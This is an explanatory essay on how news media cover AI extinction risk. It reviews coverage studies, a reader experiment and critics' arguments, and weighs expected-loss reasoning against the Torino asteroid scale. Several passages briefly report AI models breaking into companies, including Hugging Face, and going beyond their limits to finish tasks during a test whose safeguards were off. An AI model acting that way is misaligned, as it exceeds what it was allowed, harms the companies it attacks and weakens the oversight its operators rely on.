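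Opinions can matter as much as money. Transformer, a publication that Tarbell owns, names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and sets out its core views on AI in its *Editorial standards and ethics*. It has also criticised groups on its own side, arguing that political committees in favour of AI safety should reveal more about their donors, and has credited Leading the Future with naming all of its donors.

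Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough.

A reporter who mentions that a source owns shares still has to check the source's claim. Readers need to know more about the source when nobody can check it. OpenAI had much to gain from proving the local smoothing conjecture, but a computer can check every line of the proof, so the company's motives are irrelevant to whether the proof is correct. When the claim is one person's estimate of the chance of extinction, readers have little to go on except the person and the reasons given.

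## What studies of coverage and its readers have found

The Washington Examiner's list of topics in articles by Tarbell fellows was a rough form of content analysis, in which researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count the results. Academic researchers have counted more carefully, but their conclusions can seem incompatible. Some found that the press passes on the AI industry's optimism, and others found that it dwells on danger.

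### How content analysis works

Researchers start by choosing a sample, such as every article from three newspapers in one year that mentions AI in its headline or first paragraph. They then write a codebook, which lists questions about each article and a fixed set of answers to each question. "Does the article mention that AI could cause human extinction?" is a better question than "Is this article alarmist?", because two sensible people could disagree about whether an article is alarmist. The researchers still have to decide whether a joke about killer robots counts as mentioning extinction.

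Next, two or more people, called coders, separately read some of the same articles. If their answers often differ, the researchers clarify the rules or train the coders further. Once the answers match well enough, the coders can divide up the remaining articles with little risk that the results will depend on who read which ones.

The percentage of matching answers is a misleading measure of agreement when coders are looking for something rare. Two people who answered "no" for every article without reading any would agree every time. Many researchers therefore use a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

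α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the coders and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders did no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

Suppose two coders check whether ten articles mention extinction. Both answer "no" for eight articles and "yes" for one, and they disagree about the last, so Dₒ is 0.1. Together they have given 20 answers, 17 "no" and 3 "yes". Dₑ is the chance that two of these answers, drawn at random without replacement, differ, which is 2 × (17 × 3)/(20 × 19), or about 0.27. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.27, or about 0.63, which is too low for most purposes even though the coders agreed on 90% of the articles.

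If more of the articles mention extinction, the coders might both answer "yes" for five and "no" for four, and again disagree about one. With 11 "yes" and 9 "no" answers, Dₑ rises to about 0.52 and alpha to 0.81. The coders still agree on 90% of the articles, but luck is now a much less likely explanation.

A high alpha shows only that the coders applied the rules the same way. If the codebook counts every story about job losses as a warning of doom, two careful coders can agree perfectly and still produce a misleading count.

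### Coverage before ChatGPT

In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published an analysis of eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from companies, on subjects ranging from running shoes to sex robots. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a company said it would solve.

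The study's best-known figure is that 33% of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The institute's summary describes this as the share of articles "based on industry sources", but Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes it as the share of individual sources. Nielsen co-wrote the study, so his version is probably right. The difference matters because an article that quotes one executive and four critics uses an industry source but isn't based on one.

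Nielsen also cites Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who reviewed 30 studies and found that most of the research described "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In the years before ChatGPT, a typical AI article was more likely to be about a product than about killer robots. Stories about killer robots did exist, and computer scientists had told Nielsen privately that the press was obsessed with them. In 2018 Brennen blamed the focus on products partly on newspapers' cuts to specialist science and technology reporting. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) described the wider public conversation about AI as "part hype, part hysteria, part thoughtful debate".

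Vicsek and colleagues looked for hype in three American newspapers' coverage from July 2021 to June 2022. Their definition of hype requires both superlatives and rising attention. They took 100 articles from the Wall Street Journal, 60 from the New York Times and 48 from the Washington Post. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, and agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.80.

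A study of 208 news articles found little hype. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had disappointed, and complaints were more common than promises. The promises usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and 90% were mainly about the present. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be critical. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment.

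Overall, benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the articles and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. This positive balance comes entirely from the Wall Street Journal, which supplied nearly half of the sample and emphasised benefits in 58% of its articles. The published percentages imply that 46% of the articles in the other two newspapers combined were mainly about costs and 34% were mainly about benefits.

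The choice of sources was even more closely related to tone. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Vicsek and colleagues included university researchers discussing their own systems among those with a stake, because they are attached to their work and may be looking for funding. These figures do not prove that interested sources make reporters more positive. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company and probably has something good to report anyway, while a reporter covering a wrongful arrest is likely to call other people.

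This study is weak evidence about whether newspapers exaggerate the danger of extinction. Vicsek and colleagues coded only positive hype, so predictions of catastrophe did not count as hype. The sample also ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by then these newspapers were publishing less about AI than in 2019. Vicsek and colleagues recognised both limits and wrote that later coverage appeared to have amplified "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI with predictions of catastrophe.

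### Coverage after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used 5,846 articles from the most visited English-language news sites with free access. Attention to AI rose tenfold. They analysed more than 49,000 sentences using frame semantics, a method from linguistics that treats a word as calling up a typical situation with several roles. The verb "warn", for example, implies a person who gives a warning, a person who receives it and a danger. They found that experts and political leaders had become more central to the coverage, and that AI had become more closely associated with danger.

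Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest theme, at 37%, was "impending danger". Another 26% of headlines explained what AI was or reported a new feature, 13% described something useful it could do, and 11% described errors or misuse. The rest were mostly jokes and accounts of journalists trying out chatbots. Half of the Daily Star's headlines and about a third of the Guardian's were classed as impending danger, but Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-wing and right-wing newspapers.

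The "impending danger" category covers much more than extinction. One example quoted Musk warning of "annihilation", but another was the Daily Mail's "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". Roe and Perkins did not separate the two kinds of danger, so their 37% can't be read as the share of headlines about human extinction. They developed the themes by reading the headlines and looking for patterns, and they acknowledged that their interpretations might have introduced some bias.

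Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, tried to measure "AI anxiety", the unease that headlines convey by presenting AI as an alien force acting on its own. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of five Western countries, over the year centred on ChatGPT's release. They gave each headline a score from 0 to 10 based on nine features, such as whether AI was the grammatical subject, whether it was described as doing something only people do, and whether the headline mentioned a danger such as AI escaping control. They combined the features using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the features that best capture how the headlines differ.

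After ChatGPT's release, the number of AI headlines rose from 273 to 1,409 and the average anxiety score rose by about 11%. The score fell by 7% in the national newspapers but rose by 61% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms were less prepared for the sudden interest in AI. The score mostly changed less in newspapers that had covered AI steadily.

The 61% increase in the regional average may partly reflect a change in which newspapers supplied the headlines. Four of the five regional newspapers had smaller increases, between 16% and 59%. The paper's growth figures imply that La Voz de Galicia, the Spanish newspaper with the lowest anxiety score of all ten, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT's release but only about a third afterwards. If the regional average pools all the headlines, this shift would have raised it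 even if no newspaper had changed its style.

The index also measures more than fear. Questions, pronouns, references to the future and simple wording all raise a headline's score, because Sanguinetti and Palomo associate them with clickbait, while naming particular people or places lowers it. A harmless headline such as "Will AI plan your next holiday?" would score on several features. The researchers see this breadth as an advantage because they wanted to distinguish realistic headlines from distorted ones, not negative from positive. But a rise in the index alone does not show that newspapers were predicting more disasters.

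João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen looked for recurring ways of talking about AI in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo. Their sample ran from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as undecided, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Journalists at all three also compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

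Magalhães said the results challenged the claim that journalism had systematically hyped AI, but did not "exactly let journalists off the hook". In his view, presenting AI as inevitable served the big technology companies, and newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it. An article can describe AI's abilities without exaggeration and still leave readers thinking that nobody has any choice about its use.

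For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to group millions of newspaper articles and posts on X from 2018 to 2024 by topic. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the three main debates they identified was about how AI should be used, and particularly whether to slow down or speed up its development.

### How often news stories mention extinction

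Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted existential risk as a separate category. They gathered English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported effects of AI and to summarise each negative effect. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles.

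About half of these articles (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and about a third (32.9%) mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Cognitive risks, which include relying too much on AI, were mentioned in 14.2%, and harmful content in 8.3%. Existential risks were mentioned in 7.2%, and only environmental risks (1.9%) came up less often. An article could count in more than one category.

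These percentages are out of only the articles that reported something bad about AI. The 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and his co-authors downloaded. Their existential category was also fairly broad, since it covered loss of control leading to war as well as the end of humanity.

However, a passing mention counts the same as a front-page investigation, and an average over almost three years can hide a month when many articles mentioned extinction. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so the sample leans towards free news sites. The ranking also covers only six of the twelve broad categories of risk they found, because GPT-4o was not good enough at recognising the other six.

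Two of the researchers independently coded 1,060 of the summaries and agreed closely with each other (alpha = 0.97), but GPT-4o coded almost all the others. Compared with the researchers' own coding, GPT-4o's answers scored an average of only 0.60 out of 1 across all the categories, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong labels. The researchers thought many of its answers were reasonable alternatives, but judged about 15% to be plainly wrong. Errors on this scale could easily change the order of harmful content and existential risk, which are only about a percentage point apart, but are very unlikely to explain why societal risks appeared seven times as often as existential ones.

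In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles from six countries and compared 69 American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their collected articles, and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%. GPT-4o scored 0.90 against human answers on the study's categories.

The second study has no separate category for existential risk and counts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with ordinary malfunctions. It found that 20% of the American articles mentioned something in that category, but this figure doesn't show how many mentioned extinction. Left-leaning outlets wrote about problems such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning ones focused on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control.

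The percentages for discrimination are even harder to interpret without reading the articles. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 25% of those from left-leaning outlets. Many of the right-leaning articles were about bias against conservatives, or about Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and about the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

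### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from differences in their coding rules. For example, PinkNews' headline about Hubinger, "More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans", would be coded differently in each study.

| Study | How its rules would probably classify the story |
|---|---|
| Roe and Perkins | "Impending danger", judging by the headline alone |
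| Sanguinetti and Palomo | High anxiety, because AI is the subject of "could kill" and the headline names nobody |
| Allaham and colleagues, first study | Existential risk, however little of the article is about it |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Mainly about costs, with no hype |
| Reuters Institute | Quotes an industry source, because Hubinger works for Anthropic |

These classifications don't contradict each other, even where their figures look furthest apart, at 37% for impending danger and 7.2% for existential risk. Roe and Perkins count the Daily Mail's headline about a quarter of jobs as impending danger, but Allaham and his co-authors would count it as an economic risk, which is part of their largest category.

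Studies also differ in how they classify positive headlines. Roe and Perkins classed only 13% of headlines as positive, whereas Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive headlines than negative ones both before and after ChatGPT. Sanguinetti and Palomo used software that sorted headlines into positive and negative, while Roe and Perkins had a separate category for neutral explanations. Sanguinetti and Palomo themselves distrusted the software, and they could not say whether El País's "Artificial intelligence to detect breast cancer in the poorest women" was positive or negative.

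Studies of headlines also tend to find more drama than studies of articles, because editors write headlines to attract attention and leave the qualifications for the article. The period a study covers matters a good deal. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ends before ChatGPT was released. The British and Málaga samples end on 30 and 31 May 2023, just as the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so they miss almost all of the reaction to it.

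The studies agree most about change over time. Ryazanov and his co-authors used different methods from the Málaga researchers, but both groups found far more coverage after ChatGPT's release, and a darker tone. One group found a tenfold increase and the other a fivefold increase, which is unsurprising because they searched different outlets. The finding that existential risk makes up a small share of coverage comes from one large count, but no other study here contradicts it.

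None of these researchers systematically checked whether the claims in the articles they studied were true or well supported, so they did not measure hype in the sense of claims stronger than their evidence. If AI really is dangerous, frightening headlines may be accurate and calm coverage may understate the risk. To measure exaggeration, coders would have to compare each article with the research paper, interview or post behind it, which takes much longer than judging whether a headline is gloomy.

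### An experiment with readers

Some critics argue that extinction stories distract people from harms that AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, call this the "distraction hypothesis". They tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, allowed nobody to take part twice, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

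Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that only the subject would differ between groups.

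Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. For "capability", they rated how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that people might be mixing up an outcome's likelihood with its seriousness, so in the second they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact if the outcome occurred. The third experiment included all three questions.

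The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase in the third experiment was 0.31 points, but the statistical evidence for it was weak.

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes that Hoes and Gilardi found:

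| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Less than 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
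| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally take values below 0.05 seriously. Hoes and Gilardi had publicly registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. They adjusted the P values upwards because, with so many tests, a few would probably fall below 0.05 by chance.

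Only one of the seven estimates suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. The third experiment tested this again with a larger sample, and every participant rated all the outcomes rather than one chosen at random. It found a slight rise, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

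The third experiment did not find that extinction headlines reduced concern about immediate harms, and it was precise enough to make a large reduction unlikely, though it can't rule out a small one. The unadjusted P values imply 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data) that go no lower than about −0.2 for the ten-point questions. Reading five extinction headlines might therefore have reduced concern by a fifth of a point, but probably not by much more. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction, in the first experiment, where people who read about extinction also became more worried about immediate harms.

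In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, since the death of everyone would be far worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps they didn't take it literally, or perhaps a scale that stops at ten was too narrow to show the difference.

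Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". She had earlier described existential fears on X as "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called that phrase obnoxious but pointed out that any bias it revealed would have favored the opposite result. A researcher who dismisses extinction warnings has little reason to find them harmless, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

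### What a few headlines cannot show

The experiments measured what people thought soon after reading five headlines. Outside the experiments, readers see such stories for months, choose which ones to open and hear about others from friends. The effect of five headlines might build up with repetition or disappear by the following week. The control group had also been exposed to AI news for more than a year since ChatGPT's release, and some of its members must have already read about the risk of extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who may already have known about the danger.

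The experiments also could not show whether extinction stories crowd out other news. Newspapers have limited reporters and pages, so an editor who assigns a story about superintelligence may have to drop one about faulty facial recognition, but nobody in the experiments missed a story for this reason. A content analysis could check whether the number of articles about present harms falls when articles about extinction increase. The percentages from Allaham and his co-authors cannot show this because they are averages over the whole period.

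Rating scales have a similar weakness, because a participant can give every risk a ten, while someone voting or writing to a politician has to choose which issues to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank risks in the first two experiments, which is closer to a real choice, but they used the ratings for their published test of the distraction hypothesis. Legislators have even more need to choose because their time for hearings and bills is limited, and a survey of the public cannot show how they spend it. The distraction hypothesis could therefore be right about parliaments or newsrooms even if it is wrong about ordinary readers.

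In 1968, McCombs and Shaw studied voters in Chapel Hill and the news they received during a real election campaign. They could not assign voters to different newspapers at random, so they could not rule out that editors were following the public's interests. A stronger study of AI coverage would question the same people several times over a year and record what they read. Even then, people who already feared AI might choose more frightening news.

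All these studies of AI coverage predate September 2026, when Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his estimate. The latest articles that Allaham and his co-authors counted are from October 2024, and Hoes and Gilardi's last participants answered in June 2024. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much of the news was about extinction two years later, or to how readers reacted when Anthropic's own staff said extinction could happen.

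Opinion polls could help with the second question if a pollster was interviewing people when the thread appeared and asked about present harms as well as extinction. Researchers could then compare responses from just before 8 September with those from just after. A single poll from late September could not separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of the summer's break-ins.

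## Whether coverage inflates speculative risk

Researchers can count the articles that mention extinction, but a count does not show how many there ought to be. Critics who accuse the press of inflating the danger need an opinion about that as well. Their argument, which they rarely spell out, has three premises:

1. News outlets give superintelligence and human extinction great prominence.
2. The evidence for these dangers is much weaker than the evidence for what AI already does and the harm it already causes.
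3. The prominence of a risk should follow the strength of the evidence for it.

If all three are true, extinction gets more prominence than it deserves, and readers will probably overestimate the danger. The argument depends heavily on the rule about how much prominence a risk deserves, although hardly anyone defends that rule.

### Four critics and their premises

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) relied mostly on the premise about evidence. He called extinction by software "a completely unsubstantiated claim" and accused outlets that depend on advertising of working themselves into a "hysterical froth" over it. But he misstated the claim, writing that Coxon believed software could soon gain "full human-level awareness" and that Hubinger gave a greater than 10% chance that software "goes sentient" and kills everyone.

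Bode may well be right that software is not conscious, but the warnings about AI do not depend on consciousness. Coxon's first post, reproduced in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and did not mention awareness. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano warned that week of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A program can beat every human at chess without being aware that it is playing, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did so whether or not they experienced anything.

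He also accepted that criminals could use AI to develop bioweapons or take down an energy grid. These are forecasts too, so he evidently thinks people can take a danger seriously before it has happened.

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described apocalyptic announcements as a way to build market hype and influence regulation "based on literally nothing". Tenbarge fairly objected that Coxon had not specified how AI would kill everyone, but overstated his claim by saying he feared technology with "a good chance of killing us all". In the passage The Washington Times (2026) quoted, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". Tenbarge contrasted these fears with pollution, disinformation and software that makes fake nude images of real people.

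Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), in The Intercept, argued that whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", such as those of data centres and military AI. Lennard was concerned less with whether the warnings were true than with whether they crowded out attention to existing harms. Her argument still depends on the evidence about extinction risk, because if extinction were likely, paying attention to it would not be a distraction.

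The science writer Philip Ball made the most complete case. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but criticised journalists, who seemed "ill-equipped to handle such claims". He complained that nobody had asked how Hubinger reached his number. Ball used all three premises, arguing that apocalyptic claims always get more attention than modest ones, that these apocalyptic claims had little support, and that fraud and deepfakes needed urgent legislation instead. In an October essay for Prospect, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that the real counter-argument was about framing, not probabilities. He argued that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate and that the press had assumed the technology's developers must know best.

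In December, O'Connell (2026) made a similar complaint in the Irish Times column *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, writing that the people giving warnings never seem able to name projects or companies that could be shut down, although Coxon had named two companies. The column's latest example of a "doomsday klaxon" was a call by technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. That warning came with a specific remedy, so it should not count against the people who warn of extinction without offering a remedy.

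### Small share, high peaks

Over the long run, extinction is a small part of AI news. Allaham and his co-authors found existential risks in less than 3% of the AI articles they collected from 2022 to 2024. But the subject sometimes dominates the front pages. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes one such peak in mid-2023, when Time magazine's cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY". By March 2026 the subject had faded enough for a podcast to title an episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* According to its introduction, people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Less than six months later, Coxon's resignation brought the subject back.

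Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that the September posts received huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". But the earlier resignations that Lichtenberg compared with Coxon's drew far less attention.

Counting articles can also understate how much people read about extinction. According to Freethink, the Guardian journalist Steve Rose wrote that his piece on the worst AI could do had attracted five times as many readers as its companion piece on the best. If extinction stories are 3% of AI articles and each gets five times as many readers as an ordinary one, they account for about 13% of all reading (3 × 5 = 15, out of 15 + 97 = 112). One pair of articles isn't enough to establish that five is the usual ratio, but extinction stories' share of reading is probably higher than their share of articles.

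The premise about prominence therefore holds for certain weeks but not for AI coverage as a whole. Someone who calls the press obsessed with doomsday based on September 2026 is generalising from a peak. Peaks still matter a good deal, because they reach people who otherwise read little about AI, and politicians respond to them. But heavy coverage is not necessarily inflated, and there was real news in September, including the resignation, the public agreement of senior colleagues and a summer of break-ins at real companies.

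### What "no evidence" can mean

People who say there is no evidence that AI will wipe out humanity may mean that nothing like it has ever happened, or that there is no reason to expect it. The first is true, but it doesn't establish the second, because it would be true of any unprecedented disaster until the disaster happened. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war between two nuclear powers either, and few people conclude that there is no reason to worry about one.

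Failed predictions of doom might seem better evidence that coverage inflates risk. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming as ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation. None has done so, and the magazine concludes that "demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

Suppose, though, that each of these four dangers had a 10% chance of ending civilisation by now. The chance of surviving all four would still be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. People should have expected to survive even if the warnings were sound, so survival counts only slightly against them. Nuclear war and global warming also remain dangers. The list is much better evidence that people often predict doom confidently and wrongly, so a speaker's confidence should not persuade anyone.

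Others point out that current models are too weak to be a threat. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Axios mentioned in September. That is a good reason to reject any headline suggesting that a current chatbot might kill its users, but it does not contradict Hubinger's estimate, which was about future systems.

When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to the break-in by OpenAI's models. Ball thought the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" The question was reasonable, since hacking a company is far from killing everyone. But the incident supported one step in the argument, that models will do damage to finish a task.

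Ball also cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. These facts make the incident weaker evidence that AI can resist human control, but stronger evidence that a leading company can fail to contain a model it is testing, which is another step in the argument.

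Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario" because it depends on doubtful assumptions about how life, intelligence, technology and society develop, and because a superintelligent system would have to overcome many physical limits before it could act on such a scale. It adds that people would have several natural checkpoints at which to intervene. This is a better reply to the warnings than "literally nothing", with which Tenbarge dismisses the other side as having no argument. Which side is right depends partly on how well the checkpoints work, and the summer's incidents gave mixed evidence about that.

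The evidence for extinction from AI is much weaker than the evidence for AI's present abilities and harms. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Axios, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers it a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Experts would not disagree this widely if the evidence were strong. They have no such disagreement about whether people use AI to make fake nude images.

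Some of the present harms on the critics' lists, however, are less certain than others. Ball's list includes "deepfake subversion of democracy". Deepfakes exist, but it would take much more evidence to show that they have subverted a democracy or soon will.

### How much severity should count

How prominently newspapers cover a story should depend on how bad the harm would be as well as how strong the evidence is, because evidence alone would favor trivia that is easy to prove. It is much harder to prove that a hospital's software is harming patients than that a chatbot has misspelled a name, but an editor with reasonable grounds for suspecting the harm to patients should put more reporters on that story.

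One way to include severity is to multiply the probability of a harm by the loss if it happens, which gives the expected loss. The table compares a hypothetical fault in hospital software with human extinction, assuming a world population of 8 billion. The 0.38% figure is the superforecasters' median forecast of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, one of the lower estimates.

| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
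|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty hospital software | 90% | 1,000 | 900 |
| Extinction, superforecasters' median | 0.38% | 8 billion | About 30 million |
| Extinction, one chance in a million | 0.0001% | 8 billion | 8,000 |

By this rule, extinction deserves far more attention than the hospital even if the superforecasters' estimate is a thousand times too high. The two would deserve equal attention only if the chance of extinction were about one in nine million.

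The irreversibility of extinction adds to the case for early coverage. If faulty software denies people benefits they are owed, reporters can expose it afterwards and the government can repay them. Repayment does not make up for everything they went through, but officials can learn from the mistake. After extinction nobody would be left to learn, so reporting on the risk is useful only if it comes before the risk is proven.

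As the last row of the table shows, the rule lets anyone invent a catastrophe, give it one chance in a million, and rank it above a hospital where 1,000 people will very probably die. Nobody can prove that one in a million is too high. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any ordinary sacrifice. They add that some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would also prevent all future lives. Under the rule, an editor who agreed would write only about extinction, however low its probability.

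A well-known weakness of Pascal's wager is that a god who punishes belief is as easy to imagine as one who rewards it. Similarly, someone might claim that printing tomorrow's crossword will destroy the world, but there is just as much reason to think that leaving it out will. The two possibilities cancel, so the editor can ignore both. Warnings about AI differ because they are backed by evidence that outsiders can examine, such as models' improving skills and the damage some have done while pursuing a task. This evidence justifies considering the risk, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 10% or one in a hundred thousand.

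Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, want attention to shift entirely from the worst possible consequences to how people build AI into society. Allocating all attention this way would neglect severity, but the proposal is very good advice about what to investigate. A reporter who finds out who was monitoring OpenAI's test, and why nobody stopped it, has a story that is useful whether the risk of extinction is large or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be tiny.

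A reasonable rule for editors would be to cover a danger only when people other than the speaker can check the reasons for believing in it. Among dangers that pass this test, more severe and less reversible harms deserve coverage at lower probabilities. Front-page coverage should also depend on whether something has changed, because a danger that was equally serious last month is not news today. False alarms do harm too. Tenbarge received many messages from anxious people after sharing a sceptical thread about Coxon's posts.

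### The asteroid that might have hit Earth

Astronomers already have a formal rule of this kind. *2024 YR4* (2026) explains that the Torino Scale grades asteroids from 0 to 10 by combining the probability of an impact with the object's estimated size. An object less than 20 metres across gets a 0 however likely it is to hit. A larger one gets a 0 unless the probability of impact exceeds a threshold, so severity alone is never enough for a higher rating. The threshold is lower for larger objects, and an asteroid about a hundred metres wide reached level 1 in 2025 with odds of only 1 in 8,300.

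A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the chance of impact had passed 1%, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a potential impact. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe it as the most significant impact threat in almost two decades.

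On 18 February 2025, NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. New observations cut the chance to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025), and it soon fell to 0.004%. A year later, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule out a collision with the Moon as well, and any collision with Earth for the next hundred years (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

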